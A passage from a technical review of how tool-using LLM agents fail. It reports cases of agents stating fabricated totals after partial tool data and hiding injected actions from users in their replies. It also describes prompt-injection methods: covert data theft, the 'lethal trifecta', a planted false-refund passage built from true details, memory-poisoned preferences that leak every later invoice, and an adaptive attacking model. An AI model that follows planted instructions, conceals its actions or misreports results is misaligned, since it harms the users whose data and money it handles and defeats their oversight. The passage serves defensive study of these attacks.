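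The researchers also examined 2,087 successful runs of the existing attacks. In 71% of the overt runs, the agent replied right after the attacker's task, while in 68% of the covert runs it returned to the user's task first. The researchers attribute this to the agent's tendency to describe whatever it did most recently in its reply.

Defences were better at stopping attacks than at exposing the ones that succeeded. One defence, which checks each proposed call against the user's task, cut the new attack's success rate to between 4% and 20%, but about three quarters or more of the remaining successes left no sign in the reply.

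All four models are old, and current ones probably follow fewer planted instructions. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol has a sixth as many prompt-injection failures as a model OpenAI had in use four months earlier. Lee and colleagues also studied only single requests where the user sees just the final reply. A coding assistant that displays each call as it runs would give the user more chance to notice that something was wrong.

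In the invoice task, a covert attack might make the agent email the ledger to a stranger and then give the user the correct answer, a difference of 180. Replies can also mislead without an attacker, for example when a tool fails and the model invents a figure. The harness executed the calls, so its log is a better record than the model's reply. The harness could use that log to show the user a short list next to the reply, such as "read one invoice, queried the ledger, sent one email".

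### The lethal trifecta

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", uses "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- the ability to communicate with the outside in a way that could carry data.

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes them as three systems, one that supplies the instructions, one that holds the data and one that takes the data out. The attacker may have no direct access to the system with the data, but the agent connects it to the other two. A chain can put this combination together from ordinary parts. For the invoice agent, with an email tool added, they are:

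| Part of the chain | Private data | Outsiders' text | A way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_invoice` | Yes, prices and terms | Yes, the supplier's | No |
| `query_ledger` | Yes | Only if entries contain suppliers' wording | No |
| A tool that sends email | No | No | Yes |
| Displaying the reply | No | No | Yes, if the application loads images or shows links |

An attacker can steal the ledger only by combining these parts. The ledger tool can't send anything, and the email tool sends only what the model gives it. If the application loads images, the attack works without the email tool. The agent can read the invoice and the ledger in either order, because both outputs stay in the context, but it must read both before the data leaves.

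Someone who reviews tools one by one can easily miss this combination. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agents that use the protocol, notes that each operation in such a theft looks legitimate and only the overall movement of data reveals it. Sometimes a single product supplies the entire combination. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), a large survey of MCP servers, found a "nontrivial number" whose tools could form a complete chain. Supabase's server was one such product. There, the way out was a write to the company's own database, which counted as outside communication because the attacker could read the ticket, so whether a tool provides a way out depends on who can see what it writes.

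The trifecta tests only for data theft. An agent that lacks one of the three capabilities can still do serious harm. The planted job posting that changed someone's email address worked without a way to send data out, and a newsletter that persuades an agent to overpay Harlow Paper needs neither that nor access to private data.

The test also flags many useful agents, since ordinary office work involves reading messages, looking things up in company records and replying. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three capabilities at once. He distrusts products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

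The agent needs the invoices and the ledger to do its task, but the company can block the ways it could send data out. The application could show replies as plain text, with no images or clickable links, and the developer could leave out the email tool or restrict it to fixed addresses inside the company. A planted line might still produce a wrong answer, but it could not send the ledger to the supplier. If the agent has to write to outsiders, software outside the model can check labels on private data before each message is sent, as Shim and colleagues propose.

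## How a wrong value carries through the chain

An agent can give a wrong answer even when no one is attacking it. If a clerk mistypes a supplier number or a model miscopies it, every later call that uses the number will use the wrong one. How often this makes the final answer wrong depends on how errors in different steps are related and whether the agent corrects them.

### Multiplying the steps

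The simplest model of a chain assumes that each of its $n$ steps succeeds with the same probability $p$, whatever happens in the other steps, and that one failed step ruins the result. The chain then succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a four-step chain succeeds about 81% of the time and a twenty-step chain about 36%. Narasimhan (2026) uses the same arithmetic in *Less Is More* to show the risk of having a model make several calls in a row, since four calls at 90% each all succeed only about 66% of the time. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that even at 99% per step, the chance of an error-free run falls below half at 69 steps. They treat this calculation only as a baseline, because real steps are not independent and agents sometimes recover from errors.

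Suppose an agent processes each invoice in four steps. It gets every step right on nine invoices out of ten and every step wrong on the tenth, which is a bad scan. Its accuracy per step is 90%, and 90% of its chains succeed because all the errors fall on one invoice. If errors occurred independently at each step, only about 66% of the chains would succeed.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on simulated web services, with chains of up to 20 subtasks that the models also attempted separately. Multiplying the separate success rates predicted that 41.4% of the 20-subtask chains would succeed, but 74.4% did. (Both figures leave out two of the eleven sets of tasks, which no model could complete at that length.) The researchers think the gap is partly because a model that copes with the early subtasks in a set tends to cope with the later ones. The grading also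 contributed, because it checked only the last subtask and the earlier ones that the result depended on, so a model could fail some steps without failing the chain. The results therefore don't show how much of the gap comes from the agents rather than the grading.

Dependence on earlier steps can also make chains less reliable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make new errors when its context contains its earlier ones. Based on a manual reading of failed runs, the paper estimates that something similar happened in about 20% to 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark, though it notes that judging individual steps is subjective.

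To include recovery, Wang and colleagues use a model with three states. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or has failed for good. The table gives the probability of each state at the next step:

| State now | Clean next | Contaminated next | Failed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | $1-q$ | $q$ | 0 |
| Contaminated | $r$ | $1-r-b$ | $b$ |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$. A contaminated run recovers with probability $r$ or fails with probability $b$. If $r$ is zero, the chance that a run is still clean after $n$ steps is $(1-q)^n$. In an illustrative example from Wang and colleagues, $q$ is 3% and $b$ is 5%. About 10% of runs then avoid failure for 100 steps if recovery is impossible, and about 60% do if $r$ is 25%. Recovery can therefore make a large difference even when the rate of new errors stays the same.

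*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It predicts that real runs will divide more sharply into those that go well and those that go badly wrong.

### One wrong supplier number

Suppose Harlow Paper's invoice has S-1024 where it should have S-1042, and S-1024 belongs to another supplier.

| Step | What the agent does | What it gets or reports | Is the step itself correct? |
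|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieves the invoice | S-1024 and a total of 1,860 | Yes, it is the right document |
| 2 | Queries the ledger for S-1024 | A real entry for 2,310 | Yes, for that number |
| 3 | Compares the two amounts | "The invoice and the ledger differ by 450" | Yes, for those amounts |

The true difference is 180. The agent followed the procedure correctly, and no tool reported an error. If the user had asked only whether the amounts match, the agent would have given the right answer by luck.

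The fixed ledger query returns only a date and an amount, so the output doesn't show whose entry it is. Repeating the query would return the same entry, because the error is in the query's argument. Rereading the invoice would reveal the error if the model had miscopied the number, but not if the invoice was misprinted.

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested data-analysis agents on errors like this one. In one example, a user asks which store had the highest revenue, and the tool returns the right amount with the wrong store's name. The amount is plausible, so the agent has to go back to the table and check which store it belongs to. Tao and Yin left the tables unchanged and altered only what the tools returned. Across 118 tasks, success rates in three agent frameworks fell from 92–99% to 59–67%, a drop of 26 to 39 percentage points depending on the framework. Most of the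 tables had fewer than a dozen rows, so checking them would have been easy.

### Measuring the effect of one wrong argument

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran seven models on the same tasks twice, once normally and once with a wrong argument in the first tool call. The harness changed the argument after the model had written the call and before the tool ran, for example by replacing London with Manchester or one patient's number with another's. The new value always fitted the tool's schema. In the London case, the model then received the result for Manchester and continued the task.

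Ordinary software scored the runs by computing which calls the task required and what they should have returned. It counted a run as correct only if both the agent's calls and its answer were right.

| Runs compared | Error rate, normal | Error rate, with the wrong argument | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,085 pairs | 52.4% | 74.5% | 22.0 points |
| The 376 pairs where the altered run's calls ran cleanly | 26.3% | 71.0% | 44.7 points |

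The second row is a better guide to what happens once a wrong value gets through. In many of the other pairs, the wrong value never got through. Gemini 2.0 Flash called no tools in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so its error rate was about 95% with or without the change. The increase alone would make the model look very robust. But the second row is weaker evidence of cause, because the altered argument could itself affect which runs count as clean.

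Agents rarely repaired the error. In 286 pairs, the wrong argument turned a correct run into an incorrect one, and in 157 of these the agent never repeated the call with the right value. In nearly all of those 157, the model had originally written the right value, so repeating that call would have fixed the problem.

Gurram also had a panel of three LLMs judge the answers, and the error rate they reported rose by only 2.5 points. The judges compared each answer with a reference text, but the references described the task (such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai") instead of giving the correct result. The judges marked about two thirds of the answers wrong whether or not the argument had been changed. Someone reviewing the invoice agent's replies without the records would have the same difficulty, since "differ by 450" looks as plausible as "differ by 180".

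The exact figures may not apply to current agents. The models are old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and o3-mini, and the tools were simulated. All the models ran in one harness, which didn't show them the schemas for the tools' arguments. If a model wrote a call and a final answer together, the harness ended the run without making the call. Gurram changed only the first call and ran each version of a task once.

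### When the model makes the first mistake

In Gurram's experiment, the harness introduced the error. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that models make themselves. Later calls in a chain might go wrong because a longer context makes the model less accurate, or because an earlier mistake has left it with a wrong value. To separate these causes, the researchers ran the same chains both with a corrected history before each call and with the model continuing from its own earlier calls, including any mistakes.

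If $p_t$ is the share of correct calls with a corrected history and $g_t$ is the share with the model's own history, the loss is

$$L_t = 1 - \frac{g_t}{p_t}$$

This gap measures how much accuracy a model loses because of its own earlier mistakes, apart from any effect of a longer context. On chains of six calls, Llama 3.1 8B made 57.2% of its calls correctly with a corrected history and 17.9% with its own, a relative loss of 69%. ALLaM 2 7B, another small model, lost 68%. Three larger models made few or no mistakes on these simple number tasks, so the test provides little evidence of how well they would cope with an earlier mistake.

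The gap doesn't measure how well a model works after a mistake, because each tool calculated its output with constants the model never saw. A model with a wrong number couldn't work out the right one. None of the 869 calls made after a mistake matched the expected call, and a match would have been luck. Noorain and colleagues then rescored the calls, giving credit if the model continued correctly from the number it had. By that standard, an earlier mistake reduced accuracy by only 15% for Llama and 32% for ALLaM. Most of the loss in the original scores came from models working correctly with wrong numbers, as in the invoice example.

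### Errors with and without a message

When a tool fails with an error message, the agent can see that something is wrong. A silent error is a wrong output in the right form, with no error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the two in 1,920 trials with six models. In most trials, a tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a renamed argument or returned a plausible wrong value, and the remaining trials had no fault.

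| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An error message | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A normal result, with no fault | 26.8% |

The last row matters because agents sometimes report problems that don't exist, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that happened to coincide with a real error. Telling two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference.

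The study's recovery figures can miss errors in what an agent reports, because Kraishan measured only what the agents changed in the simulated environment. Runs with a silent error ended in the same state as a normal run 60.4% of the time, close to the 63.3% for two normal runs of the same task. The Harlow Paper check changes nothing in the environment, so an agent that reported 450 instead of 180 would count as fully recovered.

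In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four models on tasks with real files and databases, and introduced nine kinds of fault over 2,100 runs. They graded each answer as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact, and as an honest failure if it reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

| Model | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
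|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

Fabrication depended more on the kind of fault than on the model. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabricated answer. When the system denied access to a file, 15.3% ended in a fabricated answer and 78.1% in an honest failure. In one run with partial data, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported their sum, 32,000, as the total revenue. The actual total was 48,750. "Fabricated" is a harsh word here, since the agent correctly added the rows it received, but the user still got a false total with no warning.

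To check that the content of the tool's output caused the fabrication, the researchers kept the fault in the same place and changed only what the tool returned. The model fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data and in 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) also found that whether the tool signals its failure matters most. None of the nine agent frameworks it examined specifies what a model should do when a tool fails.

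Telling the agent never to invent values reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but not for partial data, where an agent with no sign that rows are missing has no basis for applying the instruction. Using a second, stronger model to monitor the agent and software to check its figures lowered the overall rate to 10.8%. With partial data, the rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because the monitor started only after an error message and a total calculated from the available rows matched everything the tools had returned.

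The two studies' findings on reasoning seem to conflict. Fabrication rose to 25.6% when Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning, which suggests that reasoning helps them spot bad data. In Kraishan's trials, however, the rate at which reasoning models noticed faults was 9.3 points lower than for ordinary models from the same families, and they recovered no more often. Kaynar and colleagues changed how a model was run, while Kraishan compared separately trained models. Kraishan also counted a fault as noticed only if what the agent wrote next showed that it had noticed. Neither result justifies choosing a reasoning model to catch silent errors.

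### From noticing an error to correcting it

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, tested ten more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on e-commerce tasks. They stopped recorded runs at 167 points and had each model continue from there with a correct value, a plausible wrong one or an obvious failure. The rest of the history was the same.

| Value in the history | Task success across the ten models |
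|---|---|
| Correct | 72–83% |
| Obvious failure | 51–56% |
| Silent error | 28–40% |

Silent errors did more damage than missing values, even though the agent could have recovered in every case by calling the original tool again. The models detected the silent error in only 21% to 34% of runs. In those runs, agents succeeded 39% of the time if they didn't repeat the call and 66% if they did. Some agents fetched the right value and then replaced it with a rule of their own, or added claims that the data didn't support. Zhang and colleagues told three models to treat every tool result as potentially unreliable. The models detected more errors and repeated more calls, but their success rates improved much less, and Claude Opus 4.8's didn't improve at all.

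Success was 31% for silent errors near the start of a task and 40% for those near the end, probably because an early error affects more of the later steps. There were only 13 late cases, so the difference is uncertain.

An agent often has the information it needs to find the error. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. When agents did respond to a problem, they typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, and no response fully removed the error. These percentages are provisional because an LLM annotated the runs and the researchers have not yet had people check the annotations.

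A second attempt helps only if it brings in better evidence. Tao and Yin found that running the task again worked well when the tool had returned one wrong result. When the tool kept returning wrong results, agents sometimes checked the answer and still adopted the wrong one. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested automatic warnings about silent failures and found that they helped when they listed tools the agent could use to recover, but made no difference otherwise.

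In the invoice task, an agent warned that the ledger result looks suspicious might just repeat the query for S-1024 and get the same entry. If the harness checks the number against the supplier list, it could also give the agent a tool to look up Harlow Paper in that list. The agent could then find S-1042 and query the right entry, even if the invoice was misprinted.

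## How an injected instruction carries through the chain

A wrong supplier number spoils the ledger query whether or not anyone notices it. A planted instruction needs more. The agent has to read the text that contains it, and the model then has to generate the call that the text asks for. As with a planted document, the chance of success is a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{read})$$

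If the attack succeeds, it may cause only one extra call, or it may affect later steps and even tasks the user starts weeks afterward.

### Whether the agent reaches the text

An attacker who controls one web page or invoice usually can't control whether or when the agent opens it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) measured how much the timing matters. Each of 20 tasks had a planned sequence of three tools, and the harness added an instruction to the output of one tool. The instruction's depth is that tool's place in the sequence. An attack succeeded if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in the arguments of a tool that could act on it. GPT-4o mini, an old model, ran each task once at each depth.

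| Depth | Runs that reached the instruction, out of 20 | Runs that followed it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Most failures after depth 1 happened because the agent finished before it read the injected instruction. In one task, the user asked what meetings they had that week. The agent emailed data to the attacker when the instruction was in the calendar's output. When the instruction was in the contact list, the agent answered from the calendar and never opened the list. The tasks needed only three tools, so an agent could reach depths 4 and 5 only by making extra calls. The zeros at those depths are therefore not evidence about chains that need five tools.

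Among the runs that reached the instruction, the share that followed it also fell, from 67% to 57% to 29%. Rashidi hypothesizes that earlier harmless outputs anchor the model to its task. The 57% and 29% figures are based on seven runs each. In one of the two successes at depth 3, the agent had also called the altered tool first, so the instruction arrived early.

Since 12 of the 18 successes occurred at depth 1, Rashidi proposes cleaning only the first tool output where cost matters. This would suit the invoice agent poorly if it must search a folder before opening the invoice. Three of the study's four file-theft tasks began with such a search, and in those three the attack worked every time at the second tool but only once at the first. An agent has to read an invoice to check it, so it will reach the text on the invoice in almost every run, whatever the depth of the call that opens it.

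Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the injected instructions at any depth. But in 9 of its 20 runs at depth 1 it called no tools, so those runs don't show whether it would resist an injected instruction. A model that seldom uses its tools is hard to attack through them, but it is also of little use as an agent. The other 11 runs are better evidence of resistance, because the model called at least one tool and still didn't follow the instruction, but the sample is small.

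Models also differ in which files they open. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a coding project's general documentation in under 5% of runs, compared with 77% to 88% for the code and data files. Instructions in the documentation would rarely reach that agent, however persuasive they were.

### Whether a later position weakens the instruction

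Guo and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of the order in which an agent reads its sources from the chance that it reads a source at all. They used one office task with four sources: a code-review comment, a chat message, a wiki page and an issue ticket. They reworded the task so that the agent would read the sources in each of the 24 possible orders, and planted an instruction in one source at a time. Over 1,440 runs with GPT-5.4, they counted how often the agent followed an instruction that it had read.

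| Place of the source in the reading order | Followed, among runs that read it |
|---|---|
| First | 6.8% |
| Second | 3.5% |
| Third | 5.4% |
| Fourth | 4.9% |

The margins of error overlap and there is no steady decline. This test is larger and cleaner than Rashidi's, but it covers only one task and one model. Other results are mixed. *ToolHazard* (2026) reported that instructions succeeded more often when the agent met them earlier. In *VPI-Bench* (2025), which tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable to late instructions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to early ones. Developers therefore have good reason to expect that some late instructions will go unread, but little reason to expect a model to resist the ones it reads.

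The kind of source made a clearer difference. In coding tasks, GPT-5.4 followed an instruction in a documentation file 2.6 times as often as the same instruction in a code or data file. People put instructions for developers in documentation, so the planted text is less out of place there. GPT-4o followed 51% of instructions at the end of a tool's output and about 40% of those at the start or in the middle. For GPT-5.4, the rates for these positions differed by only a few percentage points.

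When GPT-5.4 read an injected instruction and didn't carry it out, it explicitly refused in 33% of cases and carried on without comment in the other 67%.

Guo and colleagues gave eight models the same fixed attack text. In each of three kinds of task, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed it in at most 2.6% of the runs where they read it. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed it in 67% of coding runs and 65% of office runs. The low figures may not hold against an attacker who adapts the wording. The researchers trained an attacking model against GPT-4o and then tested it on GPT-5.4. It succeeded in 33% of 30 test cases, while three standard attack texts succeeded in none.

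### When the outcome becomes fixed

After the agent has read the invoice and its planted line, rerunning the model from that point might always give the same result, or a different one each time. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured this on AgentDojo, the set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. They replayed each recorded task up to the step where the planted text first entered the context, then let the agent finish several times from there. They did this with and without reasoning, the text that some models write before they act.

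Let $p(s)$ be the share of reruns from starting point $s$ in which the agent followed the instruction, and $\bar{y}$ the average share across all starting points. The variance of the outcomes then splits into two parts:

$$\bar{y}(1-\bar{y}) = \mathrm{Var}_s[p(s)] + \mathbb{E}_s[p(s)(1-p(s))]$$

The first part comes from differences between starting points, which already exist when the agent reads the text. The second comes from differences between reruns of the same starting point, which arise afterwards. The share of the variance that reading fixes is

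$$V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_s[p(s)]}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}$$

Take two invoices that each contain a planted line, and an agent that follows such lines half the time overall.

| Follows invoice A | Follows invoice B | $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of reruns | 0% of reruns | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

In the middle row, each invoice differs from the average of 0.5 by 0.4, so the variance between invoices is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. The total variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so differences between invoices account for $0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64$ of it. You can predict the result from the invoice with certainty in the first row, but not at all in the last row, where the result depends entirely on what the model generates next.

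For Qwen3 8B, a small open model, reasoning lowered $V$ from 0.91 to 0.62 and raised the share of starting points that gave mixed results from 7% to 28%. The outcome was therefore less settled once the agent had read the text, but reasoning did not always make the agent safer.

| Model | Tasks | $V$, without and with reasoning | Attack success, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | All four sets | 0.91, 0.62 | 42%, 32% |
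| Qwen3 14B | Banking | 0.81, 0.64 | 94%, 69% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Nano 8B | Banking | 0.53, 0.30 | 6%, 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Banking and messaging | 0.52, 0.39 | 62%, 80% |

Reasoning lowered attack success for the Qwen3 family and raised it for the other two models. The fall in $V$ is less certain for Gemini, where it could be due to chance. Not every model starts with a high $V$. For SmolLM3, another small model, it was 0.25 in both modes. Jia and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure this for each agent rather than assume it.

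The researchers also cut Qwen3 8B's reasoning short on banking tasks and had the model continue from the cut several times. The first 30% of the reasoning resolved about a third of the uncertainty about the outcome that remained after the model read its input, and the first 70% resolved about three fifths. This suggests that the written reasoning helps produce the outcome rather than only describing it afterwards. It is still an incomplete guide to what the agent will do. In one run, a planted request to change the account password did not appear in the first half of the reasoning, yet the agent changed the password in that run and in all four continuations. Conversely, nearly half of the runs that resisted an injection had discussed it.

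The effect of reasoning on $V$ depended on how the attack was worded. Reasoning lowered $V$ by 0.25 on the banking tasks when the text posed as a message from the user, but by only 0.06 when the text openly told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. The model reasoned for about as long in both cases. Jia and colleagues suggest that the first text leaves the model more to weigh up because it creates two requests that seem to come from the same person, but they haven't tested this directly.

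Without reasoning, two runs from the same starting point agreed 90% to 99% of the time for most models. With reasoning, they agreed 65% to 94% of the time. Average success rates across a set of tasks stayed fairly stable, but small differences did not. On the travel tasks, reasoning lowered Qwen3 8B's attack success by 4.6 percentage points, but 14% of comparisons based on single runs would have shown an increase. If a company tests its invoice agent once and the agent ignores a planted instruction, the company has learned little about whether the agent will ignore it on the next run.

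All these figures come from one benchmark and mostly from small models. To keep the starting points identical, the researchers had most of the models continue from a history that Qwen3 8B had written without reasoning. None of the reasoning models would have produced that history itself.

### Redirecting a call or adding one

Whether an injected instruction succeeds also depends on what it asks the agent to do. Wang and colleagues used MetaPI to generate 183 attacks on three benchmarks, of which 104 redirected an action that the task already required and 79 added a new one. The redirecting attacks succeeded more often on AppWorld, a simulated set of consumer apps, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent's model. Only 15 of the AppWorld attacks added an action, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

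The direction is plausible. If the user asks the agent to pay Harlow Paper, an injected payment to the wrong account uses the expected tool at the expected moment, with only one wrong argument. Nothing in that task calls for an email to a stranger. Rashidi noticed a similar pattern: an instruction to forward a financial report succeeded when the user had asked for a summary of that report, while an instruction to add a hidden recipient to a thank-you email failed at every depth. But Rashidi didn't deliberately vary how similar the injected instruction was to the user's task, so other differences between the tasks could explain the result.

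An attacker can redirect an action only if the chain already includes one. The original Harlow Paper check only reads two records and reports on them, so an attacker who wanted the agent to change or send something would have to add a call. Once the company also lets the agent pay invoices, the attacker can redirect a payment instead, which is easier.

Wang and colleagues also compared attacks placed in text the task needed with attacks in text the agent only came across. Average success rates were similar, and which kind of text had the higher rate depended on the defence. They suggest that two effects may offset each other. Text the task needs is more relevant, but its owner has some legitimate say, so fewer goals count as attacks there. Because the comparison changes both the attacker's goal and the position of the text, it can't isolate the effect of either. Still, the results don't support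 the idea that an agent would be mostly safe if its search returned only relevant documents.

MetaPI's attacking model can revise its text up to 12 times, which seems to make a large difference. Claude Sonnet 5 followed almost none of Guo and colleagues' fixed instructions, but more than 20% of MetaPI's revised ones on AppWorld. The tasks differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a model that rarely follows one fixed text may still follow others.

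### Influence that builds over several steps

An injected instruction can take effect after a delay. When Qwen3 8B ran the banking tasks without reasoning, only 29% of the successful attacks took effect in the same step that the agent read the text. In the other cases, the agent made further calls first, and an attacker can design for that delay.

In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) built attacks of this kind against two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 and Codex with GPT-5.5. An automated system studied a normal run of a task, wrote planted content to suit that task, and then had the agent repeat the task without further interference. The researchers kept an attack only if it reached its goal through at least two connected steps while the agent continued with the user's work. They confirmed 479 attacks, of which 87% had three or more steps.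 In 81%, the agent still completed everything the user asked for.

In the normal run of one refund task, the agent issued two approved refunds and noted that a third order had already received one. In the attacked run, the response to the first refund contained an extra passage claiming that the payment processor had returned the earlier refund on the third order. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, and all matched. It then issued another refund of $3,612.59 and listed it in its final report as a correction.

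The planted passage used true details, so the agent's checks confirmed everything except the one claim that mattered, which made the attack more convincing. The passage also gave the agent a false reason to act, like the invented waiver on Harlow Paper's invoice, so a filter that looks only for commands could miss it.

In other cases, the influence passed through files, memory entries or the work of sub-agents before it reached the harmful call. This makes it harder to trace, as compaction does, because the agent may later mistake a claim in its notes for its own finding.

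Liu and colleagues selected these 479 cases because the attacks had worked, and their system could attempt each one up to three times. The cases therefore show that current commercial agents can carry planted influence through several steps, but not how often an attacker would succeed.

### Influence stored in memory

Many agents have a memory system that saves information at the end of a session and supplies relevant parts in later ones. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the invoice task. An email falsely states that the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent that believed this might leak one invoice, but if it had memory, it could save the claim as a preference and leak every later invoice too.

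In the experiment, one tool output in the first session of each series contained a planted instruction. The agent then carried on with ordinary tasks, starting each later session with a fresh context and whatever the memory system retrieved. The table gives results for 93 series with GPT-5.6 Luna and five memory systems.

| Memory system | Stored the instruction | Later sessions that retrieved it | Followed, when retrieved | Followed, all later sessions |
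|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, so here too we can separate how often the agent read the instruction from how often it then followed it. With four of the systems, the agent followed a retrieved instruction about equally often, and the systems differed mainly in how often they retrieved it. Graphiti stored almost every instruction, but it returns short facts about how things are related, and in a run that the researchers inspected, those facts left the instruction out. Mem0 probably stored fewer instructions because it uses an LLM to extract facts before saving anything. When Yang and colleagues had an LLM revise the planted text for each system, the share of later sessions in which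 the agent followed it rose for all five, to between 9% and 46%.

The influence usually faded. In longer series that mixed different kinds of task, agents using four of the memory systems followed the instruction less often as sessions passed. With Letta, which keeps some memories permanently in the context, the rate stayed near 15% even after more than 30 sessions. Filling the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations beforehand also weakened the attack, because the planted entry competed with more memories. Agents then followed the instruction in at most 5.3% of later sessions, and never with Letta. But a low rate per session can add up over a series. With Memora, the attack still worked at least once in 45% of the series.

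*Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that agents retrieved a planted memory in 94% to 98% of tasks close to the attacker's goal, but in only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. A false preference about invoices would therefore mostly go unused until someone asks about an invoice. When the attack was tried on the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude, each saved the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases.

Correct memories can compete with planted ones. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), which tested older models, found that an agent retrieving only three memories at a time stored nearly every planted entry but almost never acted on one. Attacks succeeded more often when the agent retrieved ten memories at a time.

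Stored instructions can also change which tools an agent uses. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an attacker plant a rule about tool use through ordinary conversation, then cleared the conversation and gave the agent unrelated harmless tasks. Across three models and two agent frameworks, the rule led the agent to choose a riskier tool in 97% to 100% of trials. It disrupted a required order of steps, such as an audit before a transfer, in 53% to 69% of trials. Neither effect occurred when the agent had only harmless memories or none.

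These rates are far higher than MemoryDojo's, probably because the two studies measure different things. Xu and colleagues wrote the rule into memory almost every time and tested it on tasks where it applied. Their results show how strongly a stored rule can steer an agent, while MemoryDojo's show how often a passage in a tool output becomes such a rule. When Xu and colleagues had the agent summarise each conversation before saving it, the rule survived in only 61% to 64% of trials, but it steered the agent every time it survived.

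Storing the developer's rules separately from the user's preferences, and telling the model that the rules take priority, reduced the share of trials with the riskier tool to below 9% in three of the six combinations of model and framework. In the other three, the share stayed between 58% and 100%. When the agent was corrected in conversation, it later returned to the planted rule in every trial because the entry was still in memory.

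Someone who discovers a planted preference has to delete it, but deleting the original entry may not be enough, because when an agent acts on a stored instruction, the memory system can save a record of that session with the instruction in it. With A-MEM, about 40% of the later sessions that retrieved the instruction retrieved at least one entry that a session after the planting had written or altered.

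## Screening tool outputs and checking proposed calls

Suppose Harlow Paper's invoice contains a planted request to email the ledger to a stranger. Software can remove the request before the model reads the invoice, the developer can train the model to ignore it, or software can check the email call before the harness runs it. These defences act at different points in the agent's loop, so each has different information available.

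| Where the defence acts | What it can see | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model reads an output | The output, and sometimes the user's request | Marking, classifiers, cleaning, parsing |
| In the model | The whole context | Training to rank instructions by their source |
| Before a call runs | The proposed call and the history behind it | Rules, causal attribution |

### Before the model reads the output

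Marking keeps the whole output and adds signs that it is untrusted. Spotlighting puts marker characters around or inside the text, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Both need little extra computation, but the model still reads the planted request and has to decide what to do with it. In tests by He and colleagues on AgentDojo, using four standard attack texts and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, the average attack success rate was 16.9% without a defence, 15.2% with sandwiching and 18.3% with spotlighting.

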